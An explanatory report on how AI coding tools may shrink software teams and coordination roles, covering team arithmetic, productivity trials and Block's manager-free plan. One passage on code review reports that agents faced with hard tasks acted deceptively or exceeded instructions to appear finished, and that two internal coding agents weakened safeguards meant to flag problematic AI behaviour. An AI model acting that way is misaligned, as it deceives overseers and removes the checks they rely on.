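# How AI-assisted software development may change software teams and the demand for developers

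## What do the people in a software organisation do, and why does coordination take so much of their time?

AI-assisted software development means building and maintaining programs with AI systems that write, explain, test and correct code. It spread through large companies from 2023 onwards and started an argument about jobs. Some people expect software organisations to shrink, because a company that uses AI for more of its programming would need fewer programmers for the same product, and then fewer people to organise them. Others think cheaper software will find so many more buyers that employers will want more developers. The United States had about 1.7 million software developer jobs in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*.

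Both lines of reasoning depend on how people in software organisations spend their time, and they spend less of it writing code than outsiders tend to think.

### One feature, from idea to release

Suppose a mid-sized company sells invoicing software to small businesses, and some of its customers ask for a way to let their clients pay in instalments. The steps below follow *Product Development Flow*, the published working rules of GitLab, whose platform other firms use to store and review code.

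The request goes to a product manager, the person who decides what a software team should build and in what order. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes product managers as the people who connect business goals, users' needs and technical work, from the first idea through delivery and later revision. The product manager finds out how many customers want instalments and what they do now without them, then writes the answers into an "issue", the single page where everyone looks up the state of a planned change. Most product managers do this without formal power over the developers. Of the 731 at Microsoft whose job details Ulloa and colleagues could check, 83% supervised nobody.

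A product designer then works out what users will see and do on the screen, usually sketching several versions and testing some with customers. GitLab wants its product managers and designers to stay at least two months ahead of the developers, so that the developers always have an already checked problem to work on.

Planning comes next. An engineer splits the feature into pieces small enough to finish within one monthly planning period and estimates the effort for each. The database has to store a payment schedule, the invoice page has to show it, the reminder emails have to change, and the tax report has to handle half-paid invoices. The engineering manager, who is the developers' boss, knows who has time and decides with the product manager which pieces to schedule for the coming month.

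Software developers, also called software engineers, then design and write the code. Their duties also include analysing users' needs, planning how the parts of a system fit together, documentation and maintenance, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Bureau counts "computer programmers", who mainly write, modify and test code, as a separate and narrower occupation, so US figures on "programmers" may cover only that group. Once the code is written, a tester tries to break the feature, for example by having a client pay the same instalment twice, and reports the defects. Many firms have few testers or none. The Bureau counted roughly one tester or quality analyst for every nine developers in 2025, and at GitLab the engineer who built a feature also tests it.

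If the feature involves several teams, a project manager may track its schedule and budget. In its profile of *Project Management Specialists*, the Bureau defines the job as coordinating a project's budget, schedule and staffing, and counts 1.09 million such jobs across all industries. Unlike a product manager, who is responsible for whether the instalments were worth building, a project manager is responsible for delivering them on time.

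These titles only loosely describe what people do. GitLab's *Product Development Roles and Responsibilities* separates a person's job title from the responsibilities that person covers, and one engineering manager may carry three of them. It lists twenty activities for the people who lead a product team, from setting a one-year direction to presenting to customers. Assigning work to a developer is twelfth. Three of the activities require the leads for product, technology, delivery, staffing, design and documentation to agree on a plan. Coordination roles are jobs that consist mainly of passing on information, planning and aligning other people's work. Project managers and middle managers hold these roles, and a good part of a product manager's job is also coordination.

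### Why shared code needs so much agreement

Developers at a company work on one large body of code whose parts depend on each other. If someone changes how the database stores an invoice, the tax report may stop working, and the person who wrote the tax report may work in another building. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) describes the resulting routine. Colleagues review each proposed change, automated tests check that it works with the existing systems, a scan looks for security holes, and somebody approves the release. Large firms must also control who may alter live systems and keep a record of every change.

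Code changes can also hold one another up. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (2026) examined three open-source communities that use the review tool Gerrit. Developers there often submit changes in chains, with each change building on the one before. Changes in the middle of a chain took the most review effort. They have to wait for the change before them, and the change after them has to wait in turn. About a third of the changes in chains were in a different arrangement by the end of review.

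The worst delays seem to happen between teams. In *Identifying Critical Dependencies in Large-Scale Continuous Software Engineering* (2025), developers reported very few serious dependencies inside their own team. They were delayed by code review for other teams, reliance on specialist groups such as security, and questions to the business side that had to wait for the next scheduled meeting. GitLab has a "Blocked" status for such cases.

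*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 about how many hours they had spent on each of sixteen activities in the past week. Communication and meetings took about 12% of their time, coding about 11%, debugging 9%, design 6% and code review 5%. Only 8% of the developers invited completed the survey, and all of them worked at one company that was in the middle of a security drive, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

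Other surveys give quite different percentages. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) spent 29% of their week writing code and 17.5% in meetings. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), which compares several such studies, reports 16% for coding in two large industry surveys and over 60% in a study that counted debugging and tidying old code as coding. It attributes the differences mainly to how developers were asked. The percentages are therefore rough, but in both studies that measured the two side by side, meetings took at least half as much time as writing code. Code review takes additional time, a median of about three hours a week among the 100 respondents to *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025). These figures cover only developers. A project manager's whole working week goes to coordination, meaning keeping people's work consistent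 instead of doing it.

### The arithmetic of team size

The classic account of this cost is by Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. If every member of a team of n people has to coordinate with every other, Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, pointed out, the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

because each of the n people has n − 1 colleagues, and counting that way counts every pair twice. Three people have 3 links, five have 10, and ten have 45.

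Suppose, for illustration, that every pair of people in a team needs two hours of talk a week. In a team of five, each person spends eight hours of a 40-hour week talking, which leaves the team 160 hours for other work. In a team of ten, each person talks for 18 hours and the team has 220 hours left, so doubling the team adds about 38%. An eleventh person adds nothing, and with a twelfth the total falls to 216. Real teams don't talk this evenly, but for any fixed amount of talk per pair, the total rises and then falls as the team grows. If each pair needs less talk, the peak comes at a larger team size.

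Newcomers also need training, which leads to Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." In Brooks's example, a manager estimates a job at twelve person-months, assigns three people for four months, and finds that the first month's work has taken two months. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, while the other two original members complete two person-months of work. More than seven person-months then remain, because somebody has to divide the work again among five people and the final tests take longer. Five people cannot do that in the one month left, so the job finishes about as late as it would have with the original three.

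Brooks said his law oversimplified outrageously. It concerns late projects, and he did not think small teams were always the answer. OS/360 had taken about 5,000 person-years. He imagined giving it to ten excellent people, each seven times as productive as an ordinary programmer, and assumed a further sevenfold gain because they would have so little to coordinate. They would still need 5,000/(10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, by which time the product might be obsolete. Companies accept big teams and their meetings because customers won't wait that long. This estimate depends heavily on how much each person can produce.

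### Teams, managers and the shape of the software

Organisations usually reduce the number of communication links by dividing people into teams. Ten people in one group have 45 links. Two teams of five have ten each, and if one person on each side handles contact between the teams, the total is 21. Brooks saw reducing communication links as the purpose of organisation in general. He also noted that authority forms a tree, in which each person has one boss, while the communication that the work requires forms a network, so companies add committees, task forces and liaison staff to connect people whom the tree does not.

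Dividing people into groups also affects the product. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structure, an idea now known as Conway's law. He reasoned that if two parts of a system exchange information, the groups that designed them must have agreed how the parts would connect, so parts designed by groups that never communicate won't be connected. In his best-known example, a firm put five people on a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) for the language COBOL and three on one for ALGOL. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

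That is an anecdote, and Conway conceded in a footnote that the claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation. He later recalled that the *Harvard Business Review* had rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. Brooks named the claim "Conway's law". The reasoning still has a practical consequence for the invoicing company. If one team owns invoices and another owns emails, they have to agree on every change to the instalment feature. Merging the teams would remove that negotiation and would probably change the software's design over time.

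The number of managers a company needs depends on the span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. Conway took about seven as the customary maximum. With a span of five, 625 people who manage nobody need 125 managers, who need 25 managers of their own, then five, then one, for a total of 156 managers in four layers. With a span of 25, the same 625 people need 26 managers in two layers, but each manager has less time for each person. A half-hour conversation with each report every week takes two and a half hours for a manager with five reports and twelve and a half for a manager with 25.

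HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026) reports that managers had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 the year before, according to the polling company Gallup. The median has stayed at five or six, and the average is higher because 13% of managers have 25 or more reports. These figures cover managers in general, not software companies in particular.

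### Coding assistants and coding agents

AI entered this system in two forms. One is the coding assistant, which suggests or explains code while a person writes it. GitHub Copilot, the best-known early assistant, completes lines or whole functions as the developer types and answers questions about existing code in a chat window. The developer decides what to keep and remains the author of the change. According to Raymond and Dillon, Copilot's version for large companies came out in January 2023 and had little competition in that market until mid-2025. By then, 62% of the 5,414 multinational firms they follow had adopted it, though all were already customers of GitHub's code platform.

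A coding agent carries out a task over many steps with little human input. Asked in plain words to add instalments to the reminder emails, it finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, corrects what fails and submits the change to the same review queue as everyone else's work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that projects accepted agents' edits to documentation and configuration much more readily than work such as connecting a program to a language model, where the share accepted fell to around 60% or lower in some periods. Agents reached large companies later than assistants did. Anthropic released the enterprise version of its agent, Claude Code, in August 2025, and Cursor, a code editor with agent functions, followed in October. Employment data that stop in mid-2025 therefore describe companies that mostly had assistants.

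### Two ways to employ fewer people

A firm that wants less labour can dismiss people or stop replacing those who leave. Economists track both through hires and separations, which are all departures from an employer, whether by dismissal or by choice. The change in headcount over a year is hires minus separations. If 100 of a company's 1,000 developers leave every year and it normally hires 100, cutting hires to 60 shrinks the staff by 4% in a year without dismissing anyone.

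Software employers have plenty of room to cut jobs without layoffs, by not replacing people who leave. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers between 2025 and 2035, but only around 18,500 of them a year come from growth in the number of jobs. The rest, more than four in five, come from people changing occupation or stopping work. Whether employers lay people off or hire fewer also determines who bears the loss. Raymond and Dillon cite earlier research on factories, which found that automation in the Netherlands pushed out existing workers, while robots in Germany mostly affected young people looking for their first job. Layoff figures would have largely missed the German losses.

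## How much more do software developers and teams produce with AI?

How many developers a company needs depends on how much each gets done with AI. Researchers have tried to measure this since 2022. Studies from early 2025 tested much weaker tools than those on sale in late 2026, so this section starts with results for current tools.

### What coding agents could do by late 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents completed tasks for the company's own researchers without human help. The work is AI research, much of which consists of writing code and running experiments. Agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures cover only the work that researchers chose to give to agents.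 EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so better agents may account for only part of the rise.

Success also varied widely by task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. An ordinary software company's work is probably closer to the second task, because new code has to fit into a large existing system and keep working when many customers use it at once.

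METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June points to a possible reason for such gaps. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, found that agents finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress is easy to check. For example, an agent rebuilding an existing program can have its copy compared with the original. Agents did much worse when a task called for strategic judgement.

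The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and counts how often judges rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, 17.9% for its predecessor and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The projects include architecture, video and product design, so the index only partly measures programming. On FrontierCode 2.0, one of the coding benchmarks on the same page, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and its predecessor 32.4%.

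A freelance project comes with a written brief and has a clear end. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that benchmark tasks are self-contained in this way, while tasks at work connect to other tasks and other people. Adding instalments to an invoicing program, for example, means finding out what customers want and agreeing with whoever owns the tax report. A high benchmark score is little evidence of how an agent would handle those steps.

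Measurement is becoming harder even for self-contained tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR's own evaluations have trouble keeping up with new models.

### The randomised trials

To measure how much more developers produce with AI, researchers need to compare developers with and without it, ideally by assigning access at random. Benchmarks can't measure this because they test what an agent can do alone.

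In an early trial, Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript and gave half of them GitHub Copilot. The Copilot group took 55.8% less time. But the task was narrow and ideal for an assistant that suggests familiar code, because everyone started from an empty file and thousands of people had done the same job before.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, studied developers doing their ordinary jobs. In trials that began in 2022 and 2023 and covered 4,867 developers, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave a randomly chosen group access to Copilot. Developers who used it completed about 26% more pull requests (proposed code changes) each week. The standard error was about ten percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers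 were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

In METR's trial of early 2025, by contrast, AI slowed developers down. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks in large projects they had worked on for years, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

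The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Cui and colleagues counted changes completed by thousands of employees of mixed experience, while METR timed individual tasks by a few people who knew their code extremely well. Somebody who already knows which line to change gains little from a suggestion and loses time checking it. METR's sample of sixteen people is also small. Its most lasting finding is probably the gap between the developers' estimates of their speed and their measured times, because so much later evidence consists of developers' own estimates.

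### Why the trials stopped working

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Tasks with AI took the returning developers 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new recruits 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect.

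The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks for the same reason. Suppose a developer has ten tasks and an agent would cut four of them from twenty hours to two. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, METR measures the effect only on the six where AI helps least. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

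Task times became hard to record because developers often started an agent, worked on something else while it ran, and then could not say how long the first task had taken. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR therefore considers its estimates of the speedup a likely lower bound. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, though its data could not show by how much.

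Between February and April, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, asking how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. Speed can overstate the benefit because people can save a lot of time on tasks they would not otherwise have done. METR puts the median change in value at 1.4 to 2 times, but says there are reasons to doubt that it is so large. That doubt seems right, given how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial were about their own speed.

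### Why a team gains less than its developers

Even a reliable figure for how much AI speeds up coding would not measure how much it speeds up the team, because coding is only part of the team's work. Suppose the instalment feature takes the invoicing company 100 hours: 40 for writing code, 20 for deciding what to build, 15 for review, 15 for testing and 10 for release. If an agent makes the coding five times as fast and the other work stays the same, the coding takes eight hours and the whole feature takes 68. An 80% cut in coding time therefore reduces the total work by 32%.

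The general rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from the design of computers. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the time that remains is

(1 − p) + p/s

and output per hour rises by a factor of one divided by that. Here it is 1/0.68, or about 1.47, so the same people could build 47% more features.

The answer depends heavily on *p*, and the surveys of developers' time give different values for it. The table shows the formula's results for the example's 40% and for three of the survey figures for coding.

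| Share of work that is coding | Hours saved if coding is five times as fast | Extra output in the same hours | Extra output if coding took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| 29% | 23% | 30% | 41% |
| 40% | 32% | 47% | 67% |
| 60% | 48% | 92% | 150% |

Dubach (2026), who writes about technology on a personal blog, puts coding at 25–35% of software development and uses the same law to argue that doubling coding speed would speed up the whole process by no more than a quarter. On these assumptions, making coding agents faster soon saves little extra time. Going from five to ten times as fast would save the invoicing company only four more hours, while halving the time for review and testing would save fifteen.

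The law has two weaknesses as a forecast. It assumes that only coding gets faster, but agents now do some of the testing and review too. It also assumes that people can move freely to whatever work remains. If only two senior developers may approve changes and both are already fully busy, faster coding lengthens the approval queue without producing more features. A real team will usually fall somewhere between free movement and this bottleneck.

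The extra code can also create work. If agents' changes are larger or less familiar, and reviewing the instalment feature takes 50% longer, the total time rises from 68 hours to 75.5 and the saving falls below 25%.

### What measurements of whole teams have found

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, compared data on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Developers in the teams that used AI most completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, and review time rose by 91%. Faros found no clear link between AI use and performance at the company level. AI use was not randomly assigned, so the heavy users may have differed in other ways. Still, pull requests nearly doubled while completed tasks rose by about a fifth, which resembles the queue in the example.

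*93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (Dubach, 2026) reports that DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, has linked AI use to higher throughput (how quickly and how often teams release changes) and greater instability (how often a release goes wrong and needs repair). Whether more releases with more failures are an improvement depends on how much a failure costs, which could be a lot for an invoicing company that miscalculates tax.

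METR spent eleven weeks between August and October at Anthropic, which makes AI models and uses them heavily, in the most direct study of a single company in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

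That estimate measures results, and a doubling is well above what the 40% example allows. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An AI company is also an unusual employer because its staff know the tools better than almost anyone and can check much of their work by running a test and reading the score. A bank replacing its payments system has less of either advantage.

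### The steps that now hold up the work

**Deciding what to build.** LeadDev's *AI has us asking, does (team) size still matter?* (2026) quotes Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, who sees gathering user feedback and choosing features as increasingly the bottleneck. In the same article, Hannah Foxwell, co-founder of the company BIMP, says some teams don't have enough work waiting to keep their engineers busy now that they work faster. These are industry impressions, and nobody has measured how common the problem is. They fit METR's finding that agents are weakest at strategic judgement. Agents can help by quickly building a rough version, so that customers react to a working screen instead of a description, but somebody still has to choose what to build.

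Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, and in open-source projects people may have stopped reading some of them. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examined 9,427 pull requests that four coding agents wrote up to August 2025. Project members accepted 6,819 of them. About 74% of the accepted changes went in without a person modifying them, and only 1,501 (22%) had review comments. Less experienced contributors were more likely to merge a change without running the automated checks.

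This is probably partly because the code was good and partly because reviewers were careless, since many of the changes were to documentation or tests, where a mistake does limited harm. Passing automated tests is a weak guarantee of quality. A METR note from March 2026 found that project maintainers would reject many agent-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark that uses tests to check fixes to real software.

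AI is taking over some of the reviewing as well. One engineering leader in LeadDev's article describes AI handling routine code, restructuring and code review, which leaves developers more time for features. The time saved depends on whether a company trusts the AI review enough to skip the human one. That review needs to be one the coding agent can't fool, because agents can fake success. METR's report on March to June found that agents facing hard tasks routinely acted deceptively or went beyond their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

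Agents have advanced most in testing. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 tests its own work as it goes, and that it can run loosely defined engineering jobs for days while directing hundreds of other agents. But when an agent tests its own code, its misunderstandings carry over into the tests. If it thinks an instalment is due on the first of the month when the contract sets the last, the test will pass even though the code is wrong. So a person, or at least a separate agent with access to the contract, has to specify the correct behaviour.

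**Release.** OpenAI's 79% success rate at monitoring training runs suggests that agents could do much of the monitoring after a release. Approving a release is harder to hand over because it depends more on responsibility than skill. Patrick Debois, who started the DevOps movement to join software development with operations, warns in the LeadDev article that companies can overwhelm customers with too many new features.

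As agents take over more of the work, the tasks they do badly make up a larger share of what remains. In the 100-hour example, the agent cuts the total to 68 hours, but deciding what to build still takes 20. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* makes the same point about research at OpenAI, where tasks that are hard to automate could eventually limit progress.

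### Activity is easier to count than value

Lines of code and pull requests are popular measures of output because they are easy to count. In February, METR said that the agent Claude Code wrote about 4% of all code changes saved on GitHub. Companies such as Block publish similar figures for their own code. These figures don't measure whether anyone needed the code, and an agent can easily write 500 lines where a good developer would have written 50.

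Even the 26% increase in the trials by Cui and colleagues is measured in pull requests. If Copilot led developers to split the same work into smaller changes, the count would rise with no extra output, and the trials could not fully rule that out. Output per developer is also becoming harder to define, because people in other jobs now produce software. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of non-developers among individual users of its Codex agent rose 137-fold from August 2025.

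METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) shows that reasonable measures of the same change can differ widely. In one example, the gain is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. The same figures result when a developer spends half of each week coding and half talking to customers, and AI makes the coding five times as fast.

- On the old tasks, last year's weekly work now takes half a week of talking and a tenth of a week of coding. That is 0.6 of a week, so the developer can do 67% more of it.
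- The developer may instead go on coding for half the week and produce five times as much code. Without AI, this new week's work would have taken two and a half weeks of coding plus half a week of talking, or three weeks in total. Measured on the new tasks, the gain is 200%.
- Five times as much code with the same knowledge of customers is not worth five times as much. If the value of the work is the square root of code multiplied by customer knowledge, it rises by a factor of √5, or about 2.24, which is a gain of 124%.

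All three are correct answers to slightly different questions. A developer who says that AI has tripled their output may be thinking of the new tasks, while the employer, who pays for useful software, should care about the value. The choice of measure also affects economy-wide estimates. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), whose work METR discusses, estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%, on the basis that people regularly use it for 11% of their work and save 80% of the time on that work. If people kept doing the same tasks, they would save only about 9% of their working time. Most of the difference comes from the assumption about how far people shift towards tasks that AI has made faster.

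The median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical and the respondents' employer sells coding agents, but the answers suggest that these researchers, who use agents all day, see them as a substitute for many colleagues.

Output per developer also leaves out the cost of agents. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. By comparison, a developer's salary of $150,000 over 250 working days is $600 a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, and most companies use far less AI than OpenAI does. But a firm that spent $2,400 a day on agents for each developer could double each developer's output and still spend more on each feature than before.

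## Why might AI shrink software teams and cut coordination roles?

The argument for smaller software organisations is that AI raises each developer's output, so fewer developers can build the same product and each has fewer colleagues to keep informed. Those who remain can each cover more than one job, so work changes hands less often. AI can also track work and pass on information that managers used to relay. A company could use AI this way without shrinking any team, and this use probably threatens managers most.

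### Fewer people and fewer links

Suppose the invoicing company has a team of eight, and each pair still talks for two hours a week. Each person then talks for 14 hours, which leaves the team 208 hours for other work. If agents raise output per hour by 47%, as in the example of the 100-hour feature, the team can do that work in about 141 hours. Four people would have only 136 hours for it, but five would have 160, so five people can replace eight. If each person still had to talk for 14 hours a week, the work would take six people, so most of the saving comes from faster work and the rest from less talk.

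A team of three needs a much bigger productivity gain. Its members have a total of 108 hours a week left after talking to each other, so they would have to get nearly twice as much done per hour to match the old team of eight.

A company's total saving also depends on what happens to the people each team no longer needs. The table shows the number of links in a company with several teams, assuming one link between each pair of teams.

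| Arrangement | People | Links inside teams | Links between teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams of eight | 32 | 112 | 6 |
| Four teams of three | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Ten teams of three | 30 | 30 | 45 |

Cutting the four teams to three people each removes 100 of the 112 links inside teams. The six links between teams stay, because there are still four teams. But a growing firm might keep nearly all its staff and build more. It would then have ten teams of three, with 45 links between teams.

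Ten small teams still have fewer links in total than four large ones, 75 against 118, but that comparison assumes every link takes the same amount of time. If a link between teams takes *k* times as much time as a link inside one, the two arrangements take equal time when 112 + 6*k* = 30 + 45*k*, which makes *k* about 2.1. Above that, the ten small teams spend more time on coordination. A ratio above 2.1 seems quite possible for teams that share code, since developers report few serious dependencies inside their own team and long waits for other teams.

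The company needs all 45 links only if every team depends on every other. Most of those links never arise if the six new teams each build a separate product, but many do if all ten teams work on the same invoicing program. So a company that splits into small teams saves the most when it can also split its software.

### One person in several roles

The instalment feature changes hands three times between the product manager and the tester, and each time somebody has to explain the work and wait until the next person is free. If each wait lasts two days, the feature spends six days waiting. If one person decides what to build and designs it, and another writes and tests it, the feature changes hands once and waits two days.

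AI makes it easier for one person to combine roles because it supplies some of the skill they lack. A product manager can have an agent build a working screen, and a developer can have one sort through hundreds of customer requests. In an April 2026 letter, *AI-Native Software Development Needs Generalists*, Andrew Ng of DeepLearning.AI argues that if a team of two has to do work that calls for five specialities, each person has to work outside their own. Even one product manager and one engineer lose time explaining things to each other, he writes, so the fastest teams he sees have engineers who make some product decisions themselves. In *AI Rewards Generalists Who Can Build New Skills*, he adds that developers who write less code can take on work that used to belong to senior engineers, such as choosing the technical architecture. Ng is describing teams he knows, and the April letter covers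 only teams of about two to ten people.

The best test of whether one person with AI can cover for a missing specialist comes from outside software. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran a one-day online workshop at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in mid-2024. They randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, the company's usual mix for early product work. Everyone developed an idea for a real problem in their own business unit, and expert evaluators scored the ideas without knowing who had used AI.

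Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on average quality than people working alone without it, or about 6%. People working alone with AI scored 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher, both about 10%. When AI was available, adding a second person barely improved average quality.

Among people working alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones. This difference largely disappeared when they used AI. That matters most for combined roles, because a developer who makes product decisions has to think about customers as well as code. AI raised the quality of pairs' proposals by about 0.15 standard deviations and individuals' proposals by 0.37. Dell'Acqua and colleagues infer that around 60% of the individuals' gain came from AI doing what a teammate would otherwise have done, though they call this estimate only indicative.

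Pairs still did better in some respects. About 15% of pairs with AI produced an idea in the top tenth, compared with roughly 8% of individuals with AI, though the difference was only marginally significant. Participants also had to choose the best of their own five ideas. Pairs without AI chose correctly about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI. Choosing well among ideas is a large part of a product manager's job, so this result is a reason to be cautious about giving the whole job to one person with a chatbot. The task was also short and ended with a proposal, so participants did not have to build the product, repair it a year later or agree on a change with another department. The people in each pair had not chosen to work together.

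### Do developers with AI need colleagues less?

Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied Copilot's effect on maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects and decide which changes to accept. GitHub gives free Copilot access to maintainers of popular projects, which it selects by ranking projects with a secret formula and setting a cut-off. Maintainers just above and just below the cut-off should be much alike except for free access, so a sudden difference between them is probably due to Copilot. The researchers followed developers week by week from July 2022 to July 2024.

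Free access to Copilot raised the share of coding in maintainers' logged activity by 5.4 percentage points. The share of project management fell by 10 points, or about a quarter. This category covers handling problem reports and requests, organising project boards and reviewing other people's changes. Maintainers with free access also worked in projects with about 17 fewer people, from a baseline of 22. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the changes to developers solving more problems with Copilot and asking other people for help less often. The shift was larger for less experienced developers, and the results were similar for those who used a company email address.

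A fall in project management is plausible, but one this large is hard to believe. Only about 16% of the maintainers used Copilot in the first year. If they accounted for the whole ten-point average fall, each would have had to cut project management by around 60 points, but it initially made up only about 40% of activity. Something other than Copilot probably contributed to the difference, although the researchers found no sign that anyone manipulated the ranking. The effect on project management also shrank from a peak of 27% to about 8% over the two years.

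The data are counts of actions in public projects, which are only a rough guide to time spent. A two-hour review of a difficult change may count no more than closing a duplicate request in a minute. A maintainer can also ignore a stranger's request more easily than an employee can ignore a request from another team. The tool was an early code-completion assistant. Agents can take over more of the work that developers used to bring to colleagues, but they also leave more changes waiting for review.

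### Passing on information without managers

*From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, published in March 2026, argued that companies have layers of managers mainly because somebody has to carry information up and down. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, wrote it with Roelof Botha, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia who sits on Block's board.

They begin with the Roman army, in which eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten such groups formed a century of eighty, six centuries formed a cohort, and ten cohorts formed a legion of about 5,000. Each commander collected reports from below and relayed decisions from above. They argue that a leader can manage only about three to eight people well, so a large organisation needs many layers, and each layer slows the information down. In a company of 625 people where each manager has five direct reports, news from a developer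 has to pass through four managers to reach the top, which can take a month if each of them passes it on at a weekly meeting.

Companies have tried to do without a traditional management hierarchy before. Spotify organised people from different specialities into squads, Zappos abolished management titles, and the games company Valve had no formal hierarchy. Dorsey and Botha think that such experiments didn't spread because large companies had no other way to move information, and that AI now provides one.

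Their replacement is a "world model" of the company, a continuously updated record of what people are building, what is blocked, where resources go and what is working. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, code, designs and plans already exist in writing, and AI can build this record from them. An employee who wants to know why the reminder emails are late would ask the system instead of a manager.

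A second model covers customers. Block has payment data from buyers through Cash App and from sellers through Square. If the system detects that a restaurant is heading for a seasonal cash shortage, it could combine Block's lending and payment functions into a short-term loan with suitable repayments. It could offer the loan before the owner looks for one, without a product manager having designed it.

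Sometimes the system will detect a customer's need but lack the function to meet it. Dorsey and Botha want these failures to form the roadmap, the list of what a company plans to build next, which product managers now draw up using their own judgement. At the invoicing company, the system might record thousands of clients trying and failing to pay part of a bill, and payment by instalments would go onto the roadmap.

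Block would then need no permanent middle managers and only three kinds of job. Individual contributors build and run the parts of the system. Directly responsible individuals each own one problem for perhaps 90 days, such as the loss of a certain group of merchants, and may draw on people from several teams to solve it. Player-coaches do technical work and develop the people around them.

The two people who proposed this plan have a stake in its success, and they say that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the plan will probably break. Block has cut 40% of its workforce, according to Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, the page for a podcast interview with him. The plan depends on conditions that many companies lack. Where people make decisions in conversation, a system that reads documents will miss the reasons behind them. Staff may write less frankly once they know that a system reads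 everything. A small invoicing firm has data only on its clients' invoices, while Block has data on both sides of millions of payments.

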